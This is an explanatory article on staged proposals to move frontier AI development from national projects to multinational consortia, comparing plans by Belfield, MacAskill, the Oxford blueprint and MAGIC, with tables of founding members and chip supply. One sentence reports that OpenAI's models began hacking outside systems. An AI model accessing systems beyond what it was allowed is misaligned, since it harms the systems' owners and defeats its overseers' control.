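# Staged proposals to move frontier AI from national projects to multinational consortia

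## Why some plans start with one country and widen later

Under a staged plan for frontier AI, one country or a small group of allies builds the most capable AI systems first and gives other countries a share of the ownership or control later. Researchers at universities and policy institutes have written several such plans. They expect AI to become powerful enough to upset the balance between states, and they would rather not leave it to one company or one government. Nobody has carried out any of these plans in full, so assessments of them rely mostly on argument and partly on the record of older joint projects in fields such as aviation and space.

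### Frontier AI and who has it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A rule about frontier AI therefore covers different models in 2026 than it would have in 2024. Many of the planners look further ahead, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

Developers create a model by training it, which means using software to run enormous amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside it until its output improves. Those numbers are the model weights. A copy of the weights is in effect a copy of the model, so a thief with enough chips can run it without paying for the training. Running a finished model for users is called inference.

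Training and inference both need compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4, two generations later, at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Belfield thought another jump of that size possible by 2030. The data centre for it would hold tens of millions of chips, draw as much power as a city of a million people and require hundreds of billions of dollars. These are forecasts from 2024, but they explain why the planners involve governments, since Belfield thought a trillion-dollar cluster would probably be beyond any company.

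In December 2026 private companies hold the frontier. Most of them are American, and Chinese developers are some months behind.

The US government has a large AI programme, the Genesis Mission, but its purpose is different. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Department of Energy effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) lists 297 projects in the first year's cohort. ("Super Intelligence" here means AI. President Trump ordered federal bodies to adopt the term in September 2026.) *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) gives the programme's size, which is at most a few per cent of what Belfield expected a 2030 training cluster to cost.

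The US government has responded to the risks of frontier AI by asking companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and it leaves the development of frontier AI to companies. The US government has no public project to build frontier AI, and no government has publicly shown a frontier model that it trained. A staged plan would therefore have to begin by moving governments into work that companies now do.

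### Four ways to build it

Writers on the subject usually compare four routes: private companies under regulation, one national project, a project of allied countries, and a project under the United Nations. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses all four in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. He tentatively prefers the allied route, in which several democracies, including the United States, sponsor and meaningfully oversee the project.

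One advantage of leaving the work to companies is that they are already doing it. Several firms compete, so no single office controls the technology, and MacAskill worries that a central project would innovate less. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that China has less cause for alarm while American AI looks like ordinary business. But competition also makes firms hurry. Basu recounts that on the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings, months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Firms also guard their models poorly. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached level three on the RAND Corporation's five-level security scale. A company at level three could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but keeping out a determined state takes level four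 or five.

A national project could impose the vetting and secrecy of a weapons laboratory. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, see central safeguards and limited spread of the technology as advantages, and rate the risk of misuse as low. They rate three other risks as high: war, loss of human control over the AI, and lasting authoritarian rule. They reason that a rival government would see a Manhattan Project aimed at it and respond by racing or threatening sabotage, and that a project in a race has little time for caution. The idea has still had official support. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recounts in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on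 whether to centralise, but warns that a careless government project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

The case for an allied project rests largely on each government's ability to say no to the others. MacAskill expects each member to insist on checks because it fears being pushed aside, and if one government turns authoritarian, the rest can oppose it. Pooled resources might also give the members a longer lead over everyone else, which he values because a developer that is far ahead can stop for a few months at a dangerous moment. His arguments against an allied project are that bureaucracy could lose it that lead and that more people would have access to secrets. An allied project that absorbs its competitors also concentrates power, even if several governments share it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues against centralising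 on those grounds, though with great uncertainty.

A United Nations project would be the most legitimate, and China would be more likely to join, which would lower the risk of a race or a conflict. But MacAskill thinks it would be much harder to set up. The Security Council could deadlock, and authoritarian governments would want concessions. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also questions how much would be gained by including everybody. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number with a say by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by about ten. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an allied project. The multiplication is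 a reasonable measure of how many kinds of opinion get a hearing, but it doesn't give the roughly seven billion people outside the coalition a reason to accept its decisions.

Belfield ranks three of these routes on seven properties, with 1 as the best. The ranking leaves out the United Nations route; Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

| Property | What it means | Private | National | US-led allied |
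|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Physical, staff and computer security prevent theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys a system before rigorous tests show that it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No harmful race that leads developers to cut corners | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | No excessive risk of instability or violent conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
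| Not prone to misuse | Little risk that those who deploy the AI use it against people's rights or against democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | A sufficient chance of happening at all | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five properties and last only on feasibility. Adding up the ranks would be a mistake, because a project that never starts has none of the other six properties. The ranks are one researcher's judgements, and they order the routes without measuring how far apart they are.

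Belfield expects an allied project to be safer and less open to misuse, partly because it includes several decision-makers. But Belfield also thinks Washington would probably make the final decisions, while the allies would be consulted and could complain or leave. If so, most of the difference between an allied project and a national one depends on how much the allies' leaving would hurt the United States.

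Barnett and Scher would choose none of these. They want governments to develop the ability to halt frontier AI everywhere, and eventually to use it. MacAskill compares only ways of building AGI, so his comparison doesn't include a halt.

### Reasons for starting small

Staging is an attempt to address the last row of the table. If an allied project looks good on nearly everything except the chance that governments will agree to it, its proponents can ask fewer governments to agree at first.

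Starting with few members can make it easier to agree on demanding commitments, which the least willing members of a large group tend to water down. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that states can avoid much of this problem by admitting members one after another, according to their preferences. The keenest states set strict terms among themselves, and later entrants find the terms already in place. Downs and colleagues checked the idea against the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. Six states signed the Treaty of Rome, a familiar example, and it would probably have been weaker if more hesitant governments had joined the negotiations.

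MacAskill's model is Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States preferred to negotiate with a smaller group because it was faster, and in 1964 it signed interim agreements with European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia. The founders left the permanent rules for a later negotiation. There is an extra reason to do this for AGI, because nobody knows how to govern a world that contains it. Forethought argues that people will design better institutions after more thought and with the AI's help.

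Belfield's reasons have more to do with money. The allies would start with a pilot, buying the next generation of chips together, building one cluster and training one model. If that went well, they would pay for a larger cluster, then decide again every one or two years. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, grew this way, one accelerator at a time. Under this approach, no government has to risk an enormous sum on partners it has never worked with. Belfield suggests that rivals would also gain some reassurance, because the more the members put into the joint project, the less likely it is that one of them is running a secret project of the same size.

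Some plans start with a small group and widen it later, partly for legitimacy and partly so that more governments have a real say and can restrain the leader. Widening can also influence how outsiders behave. A country that expects to live under another country's AGI may steal the weights, skimp on safety to catch up or even bomb the data centres, so Forethought wants such countries to receive large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty. None of this requires equal votes. The central idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that other countries need meaningful influence over only a small number of decisions, while the United States runs the project from day to day.

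### Whether the leader would ever take the second step

Under all staged plans, the leading country may stop needing its partners at about the time it is supposed to share control. At the start, it needs their chips, money and researchers, so their governments can bargain. If the project succeeds in building AGI, the AI may be able to do much of what the partners used to supply, and the leader might then need very little from anyone. The founders of the European Community, by contrast, still needed the newcomers' markets when they let them in.

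Forethought describes the extreme version, in which AI improves so fast once it can improve itself that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. It might hand power back to others, "but that would be the project's choice". How seriously to take this depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. If progress is slow and competitors are close behind, the leader would still need partners, who would keep most of their leverage.

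The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Britain and Canada gave it research and some of their scientists, but Belfield notes that the United States excluded both countries from its decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. By then they had already contributed and had little left to withhold.

A leading country can also avoid sharing control without openly refusing to widen the project. Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club?* explains that the founding states of international organisations can admit their allies and delay or reject everyone else, and that vague entry criteria let them demand more from rivals. A country could therefore keep a promise to widen an AI project while admitting only governments that vote with it. Barnett and Scher see a similar difficulty in getting a national project to change course and stop, because "those in power may have to give it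 up".

The planners' main remedy is to agree on terms before the project succeeds. A treaty can fix a date for new rules, and the members can share the physical means of control. MacAskill would give every founding member access to kill switches for the data centres and a part of the encrypted weights, so that the United States could not simply take over the machines once AGI exists. Starting small was meant to make the first agreement easier to reach, but these measures make it harder because they require the leader to make concessions from the start.

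## The published plans and their stages

If a leading country has to promise its concessions at the start, the plan has to state what happens after the founding and in what order. Most published plans leave this vague, but Belfield and MacAskill each give a sequence of steps, as does the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a more coercive proposal from 2026. The others describe a finished institution, or a coalition that ought to grow, and leave the route to later negotiators. Much of the debate also uses the names of older projects, usually the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, and each name carries assumptions about who pays and who decides.

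### Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

"Manhattan Project" here means a project that a single government funds, owns and keeps almost entirely secret. Belfield describes how the US government borrowed money for the original through bonds and put part of it into an account hidden from Congress, the Vice President and the Cabinet. Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had top priority for scarce materials. People have repeatedly asked Belfield whether an American Manhattan Project for AI should include the allies, taking for granted that the state would run one. Belfield doubts that it would, because buying the leading AI companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition.

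The name "CERN" suggests a partnership in which several states pay for a machine that none could afford alone and are supposed to settle disagreements on scientific grounds. Particle accelerators outgrew the budgets of single research groups, then of universities, then of small European countries, and Belfield thinks compute clusters are following the same path. But rival states can work together at CERN because its physics has little military use, whereas frontier AI has so much that members would worry constantly about spies. Belfield therefore prefers to compare the allied project to the F-35 fighter programme. The United States leads that programme, a private contractor builds the aircraft, and allies join in three tiers according to how much they pay.

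Of the three, only Intelsat had a second stage written into its founding agreement. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global satellite system with other nations. Under the interim agreements of 1964, COMSAT ran the system and the United States held 60.1 per cent of the votes, although important decisions also needed some allied votes. The agreements also obliged the United States to convene talks on permanent terms. Talks opened in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT, with a transition that lasted until 1979. Intelsat is therefore at least one case in which a leading country promised to give up control of an important technology and did so.

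The reasons it did so are less encouraging for AI. According to Forethought, everyone in the negotiations expected the American technological lead to shrink. The US negotiators accepted a weaker position later in return for control over the early choices, particularly the type of satellite, and tried to prolong the interim period as much as they could. Forethought acknowledges that a country whose AI lead was growing might refuse such a bargain, and this is the weakest point of the analogy.

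### The United States and its allies first

Belfield's paper dates from September 2024 and went online in July 2025. It discusses four institutions: domestic regulation of frontier AI, an international agency to monitor it, an agreement to keep advanced chips away from countries without approved rules, and a joint project called the US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership. Belfield calls the five-phase route to the partnership "stylized" and expects these institutions to take years or decades to build.

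In the first phase, governments agree on a pilot project and commit the money. They settle the structure, private partners and location, which Belfield expects to be in the United States. They order the next generation of chips because companies will already have claimed the current one. The American government brings in the chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers, finds land and electricity quickly, and runs security.

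The pilot comes next, with risk assessments and tests before, during and after the training run. It is meant to prove that the project can work and to show other developers what strict testing looks like. Belfield offers two ways to give the members access. The partnership can keep the model and let people use it remotely, or it can send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which then adapts the model for local users. Belfield compares the second method to an enrichment plant shipping low-enriched uranium to power stations. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody copied the model or retrained it for something dangerous.

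The third phase is a series of larger clusters that follows a successful pilot, and the members can stop after each round. In Belfield's cost estimates, each generation of models needs a cluster that costs roughly ten times as much as the last. Governments that joined a $5 billion pilot would soon have to decide whether to fund a $50 billion cluster, and then a $500 billion one.

The fourth phase uses the supply of chips, rather than a ban, to bring the remaining private and national projects into the partnership. Manufacturers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a fixed period. When the partnership upgraded to the next generation, it would pass its old chips to licensed firms in the member countries. A company that stayed out could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. Belfield estimates that this might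 reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. He accepts that it would concentrate power, add bureaucracy and leave less room for different approaches, so the partnership would need strong scrutiny from legislatures and courts.

The fifth phase deals with adversaries, above all China. The partnership would negotiate with them rather than invite them to join, because Belfield considers the risk of theft too high. It would share selected information about its training runs and possibly accept inspections, as the United States and Russia did under their nuclear arms treaties. A joint project would already have to tell its own members when a run was due and how much compute it would use, and it could share some of that with a rival without giving away anything valuable.

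In Belfield's plan, the allies join at the beginning. The later phases increase the budget, the share of frontier work done inside the partnership, and the range of matters on which it deals with outsiders. None of the phases is about admitting more countries, although the fourth could bring in a friendly government that had its own frontier project. Belfield's is the most carefully staged of the published plans, but it contains very little about how a country could join after the founding.

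MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" is an unfinished research note that Forethought published on 26 January 2026. MacAskill says he doesn't currently plan to take the work further, and he is sure that many of the details are wrong. He wants a reasonably good design to exist in case an event suddenly makes politicians want an international project.

In MacAskill's sequence, campaigners in the United States first persuade their government to open talks. A small group of other democracies forms a coalition in advance and makes a deal with Washington as a bloc. The founders invite everyone else only after that. Forming the bloc early is meant to give its members bargaining power. European governments also negotiated together over Intelsat, but only after the United States had committed itself to an international system without consulting them. They considered threatening to build a rival network,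 realised that they lacked the technology, and took the best terms they could get. MacAskill's bloc would be in a stronger position because it would include countries that the American chip supply depends on.

The later invitation goes to any government, including China, that buys a share and accepts the rules. It also goes to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, which would get profits but no votes. MacAskill would sell these shares in stages to help pay for successive training runs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a simpler arrangement, in which foreigners buy shares in existing AI companies. MacAskill's draft treaty is interim, as Intelsat's was. Members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. He does not specify the permanent terms.

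MacAskill also wants the monopoly much earlier than Belfield does. From the day they join, members would stop large training runs outside the project unless it gave permission. Belfield postpones this restriction until the partnership has trained several models and shown that it can do the job. MacAskill's sequence gives the project control sooner, but governments would have to restrain their own companies with only a treaty to rely on.

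Whether Washington would agree depends on what its leaders expect from AI. In one situation MacAskill considers, they think AI is about as important as electricity or the internet. In another, they believe it could soon improve itself explosively. He thinks the project is more likely in the second situation because governments would accept much larger sacrifices and allies would make much more serious threats. But he considers the first situation more probable.

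Two essays had already proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI and then share the benefits. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, which predicted a US government project to build AGI by about 2027 or 2028. He wanted close democratic allies to be part of the project. A wider group of countries, including some that weren't democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build their own superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In October, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recommended a similar "entente" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would secure the chip supply chain, gain a possibly temporary advantage, and offer the benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Both men had in mind Atoms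 for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.

In December 2024, in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues urged the United States to start working hard with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. The physicist Max Tegmark sharply criticizes this strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that it would damage America's own security whatever one thinks of its ethics. He reports that some people privately call it "crush China". A coalition that announces it is trying to get ahead also gives its rivals a reason to hurry, which is Barnett and Scher's objection to a national project.

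In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei again proposed a coalition that would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit less natural partners willing to meet its standards. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny both to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and refuse to use AI for repression. They would also try to make life outside the coalition steadily less attractive. Each country would retain "full authority over its own affairs", and Amodei has not proposed turning the coalition into a joint project.

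Amodei's scheme has no common laboratory and no shares or votes to divide. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, thinks the essay makes an important case for government power to keep dangerous models off the market, but under Amodei's scheme each member would hold that power separately. Anthropic similarly holds that democracies must lead in developing AI and that their present lead in compute lets them do so. Anthropic would still build and own its models under Amodei's coalition, so he isn't a disinterested judge of whether governments should do the work together. Still, as a description of how an alliance might grow, his proposal is closer to what governments already do than MacAskill's treaty is.

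### Middle powers first

Middle powers are countries that have real AI resources but too few to stay at the frontier alone. Two groups of researchers propose that they begin without the United States. The earlier plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It appeared about a week after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a venture that was to put $100 billion into American data centres. The paper proposes a public institution that would start with the countries of the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Canada. The institution would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, most of it for data centres.

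Petropoulos and colleagues say the institution would have to help Europe's economy and security from the first day. It wouldn't have to reach the frontier immediately, but its design would have to allow it to push the frontier forward later. Membership would grow through tiers. Full members would pay more, vote and get access to the sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and get cloud products and low-risk research. An existing member would sponsor each applicant and guide it through the process, a method borrowed from a trade agreement on the digital economy. Petropoulos and colleagues also want a list, drawn up in advance, of how the institution's rules should change as AI becomes more capable. They don't give dates for any of this.

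The membership tiers come from CERN, which has full members, associate members and observers. Petropoulos and colleagues model the research structure on ARPA, the American defence research agency that built the forerunner of the internet, and add teams of permanent staff. Programme directors would get money and a lot of freedom to make large, risky investments, and it would be good enough if one programme in ten met its goal. An executive director could appoint and dismiss the other directors. Some of the models would stay secret, and trusted companies would pay for licences to run them, so the name "CERN for AI" is misleading if it suggests that all the research would be published.

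The second plan came out in November 2025 through Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, with 29 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, call the middle powers "bridge powers". They estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. A bridge power on its own can buy American or Chinese AI and become dependent on it, or use less AI and fall behind. They argue that a group of bridge powers could build frontier models of their own by pooling their compute, researchers and data.

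Abecassis and colleagues describe what the partnership should look like but say little about how it would get there. It would have a few core facilities instead of one per member, so that enough talented people worked in the same place. The partnership could begin by renting compute, but they want it to rely as little as possible on machines in other countries, because a foreign owner could cut off access. Governments could take part as founding members, as research partners or at some level between. The founders would decide whether to license the models, release them openly or keep them in one place. They cite CERN, Airbus, ITER, Intelsat and the Human Genome Project as precedents but adopt none as a model, because all would need a lot of changes to keep pace with AI.

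Leaving so much open is understandable in a memo that needs support from many governments, but it means the blueprint has no second stage to examine. The closest it comes is an ambition to reach the frontier, keep up with it and perhaps overtake it, then use the stronger position to negotiate with Washington and Beijing over the rules for AI. Abecassis and colleagues add that even a partnership that never reached the frontier would have trained people, collected data and built infrastructure.

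A project without the United States avoids the worry that a dominant founder will refuse to share. But its members get no vote over the American companies at the frontier. They can only compete with those companies, or hope that competing will give them more weight in a later negotiation.

### One body for the whole world

The oldest and most sweeping plan is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes a single institution with exclusive permission to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban all training runs outside it above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took twenty times that much compute, so even in 2023 the ban would have prohibited repeating that run outside the institution.

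Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address whether governments could be persuaded. They do suggest that powerful states such as the United States and China might begin by championing the consortium with a few supporters, as long as they promised early and credibly that all other nations could take part. But MAGIC can't really start small, because its ban only works if it covers nearly everyone, and a long interval between the first signatures and the last would give developers time to move to countries that hadn't signed.

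The proposal sets out clearer steps for the consortium's research than for its membership. Scientists would first try to build systems as capable as existing ones but provably safe, and would stop if they couldn't. Early products would be narrow tools for problems such as curing diseases. More powerful general systems would come later, when the researchers considered them safe enough. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal alongside a worldwide cap on compute, which is meant to let the consortium work without pressure from competitors to move faster.

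The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy adopts MAGIC's central idea and tries to add the route to it that MAGIC lacks. Its world body, the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, would concentrate most frontier compute in a few secure places. France, the UK, the EU or any other willing governments would first form a coalition open to all. They would then press the larger powers to join, partly by announcing in advance which kinds of AI development would lead them to intervene.

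This part extends the deterrence argument of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The multi-sovereign version gives the new organisation and all its members the means to stop a dangerous project. Once the situation had settled, the organisation would return some of the compute to national governments and concentrate on monitoring. Central control would therefore start tight and loosen over time, the reverse of Belfield's partnership.

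The strategy asks middle powers to threaten stronger countries, several of which have nuclear weapons, when the coalition has the fewest members. A threat that nobody believes wouldn't bring anyone in, and carrying one out could start the conflict the plan is meant to prevent. These problems remain even if, as supporters would say, a world in which one country races towards superintelligence is already close to a confrontation and clear warnings make it safer.

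The table lists a plan as staged if it gives its steps in order, and as an outline if it proposes only that the group should grow.

| Plan | First stage | Intended end | What widens later | Staged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied Public-Private Partnership (written 2024, posted 2025) | The US and its allies agree on a pilot | Most frontier training in one project, plus agreements with adversaries | Spending and the share of frontier work inside the project | Yes |
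| Intelsat for AGI (January 2026) | The US opens talks while other democracies form a bloc | Jointly owned AGI, then permanent terms still to be negotiated | Membership and ownership | Yes |
| *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) | A US government project with close allies | A lasting democratic lead | The group that receives benefits | Outline |
| Entente (October 2024, revised June 2026) | Democracies secure the chip supply | A coalition of sovereign states, ideally worldwide | Membership of the alliance | Outline |
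| CERN for AI (2025) | European countries and Canada fund an institution | Trustworthy AI, eventually at the frontier | Membership, by tiers | Partly |
| Oxford blueprint (November 2025) | Middle powers pool compute, people and data | Frontier models that don't depend on the US or China | Possibly the number of research partners | No |
| MAGIC (2023) | A treaty and a ban on other advanced AI projects | The world's only advanced AI developer | Membership, open to all nations | No |
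| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (2026) | Willing states form an open coalition | A world body that mainly monitors | Membership, then national use of compute | Yes |

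## Founding members of a US-led project

In a plan that begins with the United States, the first allies to join help write the rules that later members have to accept. MacAskill's note for Forethought names nine founders. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Belfield gives only examples, which include Taiwan and France.

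### Trusted countries and chip countries

MacAskill chooses the Five Eyes because they already have ways of sharing sensitive information. He adds the other four because advanced chips depend on them, which gives these countries "hard power" over AI. He admits that the list is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything. He assumes that the US would refuse to have China as a founder. He leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later. Taiwan could still buy shares under the name Chinese Taipei, perhaps at a reduced price in return for chip factories.

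Belfield wants the founding members to be liberal democracies that can supply something the project needs. Because the plan already excludes China, it has no reason to exclude Taiwan, the home of TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips for American designers. Founders might first have to join the proposed agreement to keep such chips from countries without approved AI rules.

| Country | MacAskill | Belfield | Main reason for including it |
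|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Canada | Founder | Named | Intelligence-sharing, AI talent |
| Australia | Founder | Named | Intelligence-sharing |
| New Zealand | Founder | Not named | Intelligence-sharing |
| Netherlands | Founder | Named as an example | Chip-making machines |
| Japan, South Korea | Founders | Named | Chip supply chain |
| Germany | Founder | Not named, but eligible as an EU and NATO ally | Chip supply chain |
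| France | May join later | Named as an example | Cheap and plentiful electricity |
| Taiwan | May join later | Named | Chip factories |

MacAskill's two groups have no country in common. The governments that Washington would most readily trust with secrets are mostly not the ones its chip supply depends on, so a project that includes both has to go beyond the Five Eyes.

MacAskill also wants a small group so that it can agree quickly, as Intelsat's founders did. Forethought recounts that, within a month of the 1962 law behind Intelsat, the US government decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks. It feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays, and it expected poorer countries to demand one vote each. It also insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans, who were negotiating as a bloc. The US government might hope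 that its Five Eyes partners would act as a similar counterweight in an AI project.

But the Intelsat talks were quick partly because the Europeans had little to bargain with. Forethought expects countries with more leverage to hold out for better terms, so bringing in the chip countries could reduce the speed that a small group is supposed to provide.

### What the allies could offer

The most obvious contribution is money. Belfield expects governments to borrow for a project this large. If several shared the debt, lenders would be making a moderate bet on each instead of one enormous bet on the United States, and might charge less interest.

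The shares in MacAskill's plan suggest that the saving would be fairly modest. Founders invest in proportion to their equity, which is 52 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for the other eight together. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members split that by share, the United States would pay $520 billion and the eight allies $150 billion, or about $19 billion each on average. Later investors would have to cover much of the remainder. TSMC, which is based in Taiwan, a country MacAskill leaves out, has alone committed $265 billion to Arizona, more than all his allied founders would put into such a run.

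Chips are a better reason to include allies. MacAskill suggests that the supplier countries could put the project first in the queue, or promise to sell it all of their most advanced chips. They could also persuade TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, to expand faster. The companies need not lose money from these commitments if the project increased total demand enough. American developers already buy these chips, so Washington would gain a guaranteed supply in a shortage and better protection of the suppliers against cyberattacks.

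Belfield would draw AI researchers from the UK and Canada. MacAskill thinks foreign researchers may grow reluctant to help build AGI if doing so would leave the United States wholly dominant. He adds that an international project could attract Americans who would hesitate to work on a purely national one, and make them more willing to accept strict security.

Energy supply is a less persuasive reason to include a country. Belfield notes that Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of generating capacity and cheap industrial electricity, but he would put the project's own clusters in the United States. French power stations couldn't supply those clusters, though they could help run finished models for European users. MacAskill would put half the data centres in other founding countries, but Canada is the only one of Belfield's energy suppliers on MacAskill's list of founders. MacAskill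 also thinks electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries.

### What the United States would give up

The United States would lose some freedom to act alone. Belfield considers requiring everyone's consent, giving each country one vote, or giving extra votes to countries that contribute more money, as the International Monetary Fund does. Under any of these rules, the members could deadlock, or the others could outvote the United States. Belfield therefore expects the allies to be consulted but not given votes, while MacAskill's proposal gives them formal votes and a real check on a few major decisions.

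The United States would also lose secrecy. Several parliaments would debate the spending, and the partners would know when a large training run was due. Belfield considers this an advantage, because a rival has less reason to fear a surprise attack if the American president would first have to persuade allies and companies to support it. A president who wanted to keep the option of surprise would see it as a disadvantage. The United States could still have the first and best access to the technology, as it does with the F-35. But a government that refuses to share any access or benefits would have to build and pay for the AI alone.

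MacAskill argues to Washington that the project would entrench American dominance, since the United States would largely control a monopoly on AGI. American dominance is a poor reason for allies to join, but he argues that if the United States builds AGI without them, they will have even less control and fewer of the benefits, and might lose their power altogether. The allies' bargaining position therefore depends on how much they could harm a purely American project.

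### Whether the allies could refuse

MacAskill lists some drastic threats. Supplier countries could withhold chips and chip-making machines from the United States, or sell them to China instead. Allies could forbid their citizens to work on American projects, close their markets to American AI, or buy up chips and promise to use them only in an international project. Some might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. He accepts that much of this is far from anything governments would do now. But he thinks the threats may not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking for little and the United States would still control most of what happened.

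That seems right for board seats but less convincing for the controls that would make those seats matter, such as foreign access to kill switches in American data centres. MacAskill himself suspects that the US government wouldn't accept such controls.

guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, recommends that the allies pool their chokepoints in the AI supply chain and use them to bargain for access to frontier models. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, also credits countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea with "real cards", including their capital and markets as well as their part in the supply chain. Chatham House describes the opposite strategy, in which a country commits itself fully to the United States or China in return for guaranteed access, and doesn't spend money on a speciality of its own or join others to gain leverage.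 It would be cheaper, but a country that took this course would have little to use against its patron if the guarantee failed.

The United States will continue to need Taiwan for at least several more years. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), TSMC's first Arizona factory has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024. (These names mark generations of technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) The second is due to start making 3 nm chips in volume in the second half of 2027, and the third should make 2 nm chips by the end of the decade. The fifth, where work began on 4 December 2026, has no public production date.

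TSMC reported in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that 2 nm and 3 nm chips brought in 33 per cent of its revenue from wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips. It doesn't yet make either in volume in Arizona.

More money would shorten the wait only a little. TSMC finished the second factory's building in 2025. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that equipment would start moving in during the last quarter of 2026, and the production line then needs months of adjustment. TSMC says that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". An AI processor also needs advanced packaging, which joins the chip to its memory. TSMC began only early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, according to GeekRadar. TSMC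 has 12 planned facilities in the US, according to a US government release published by NIST, and is building 13 more in Taiwan over the next several years.

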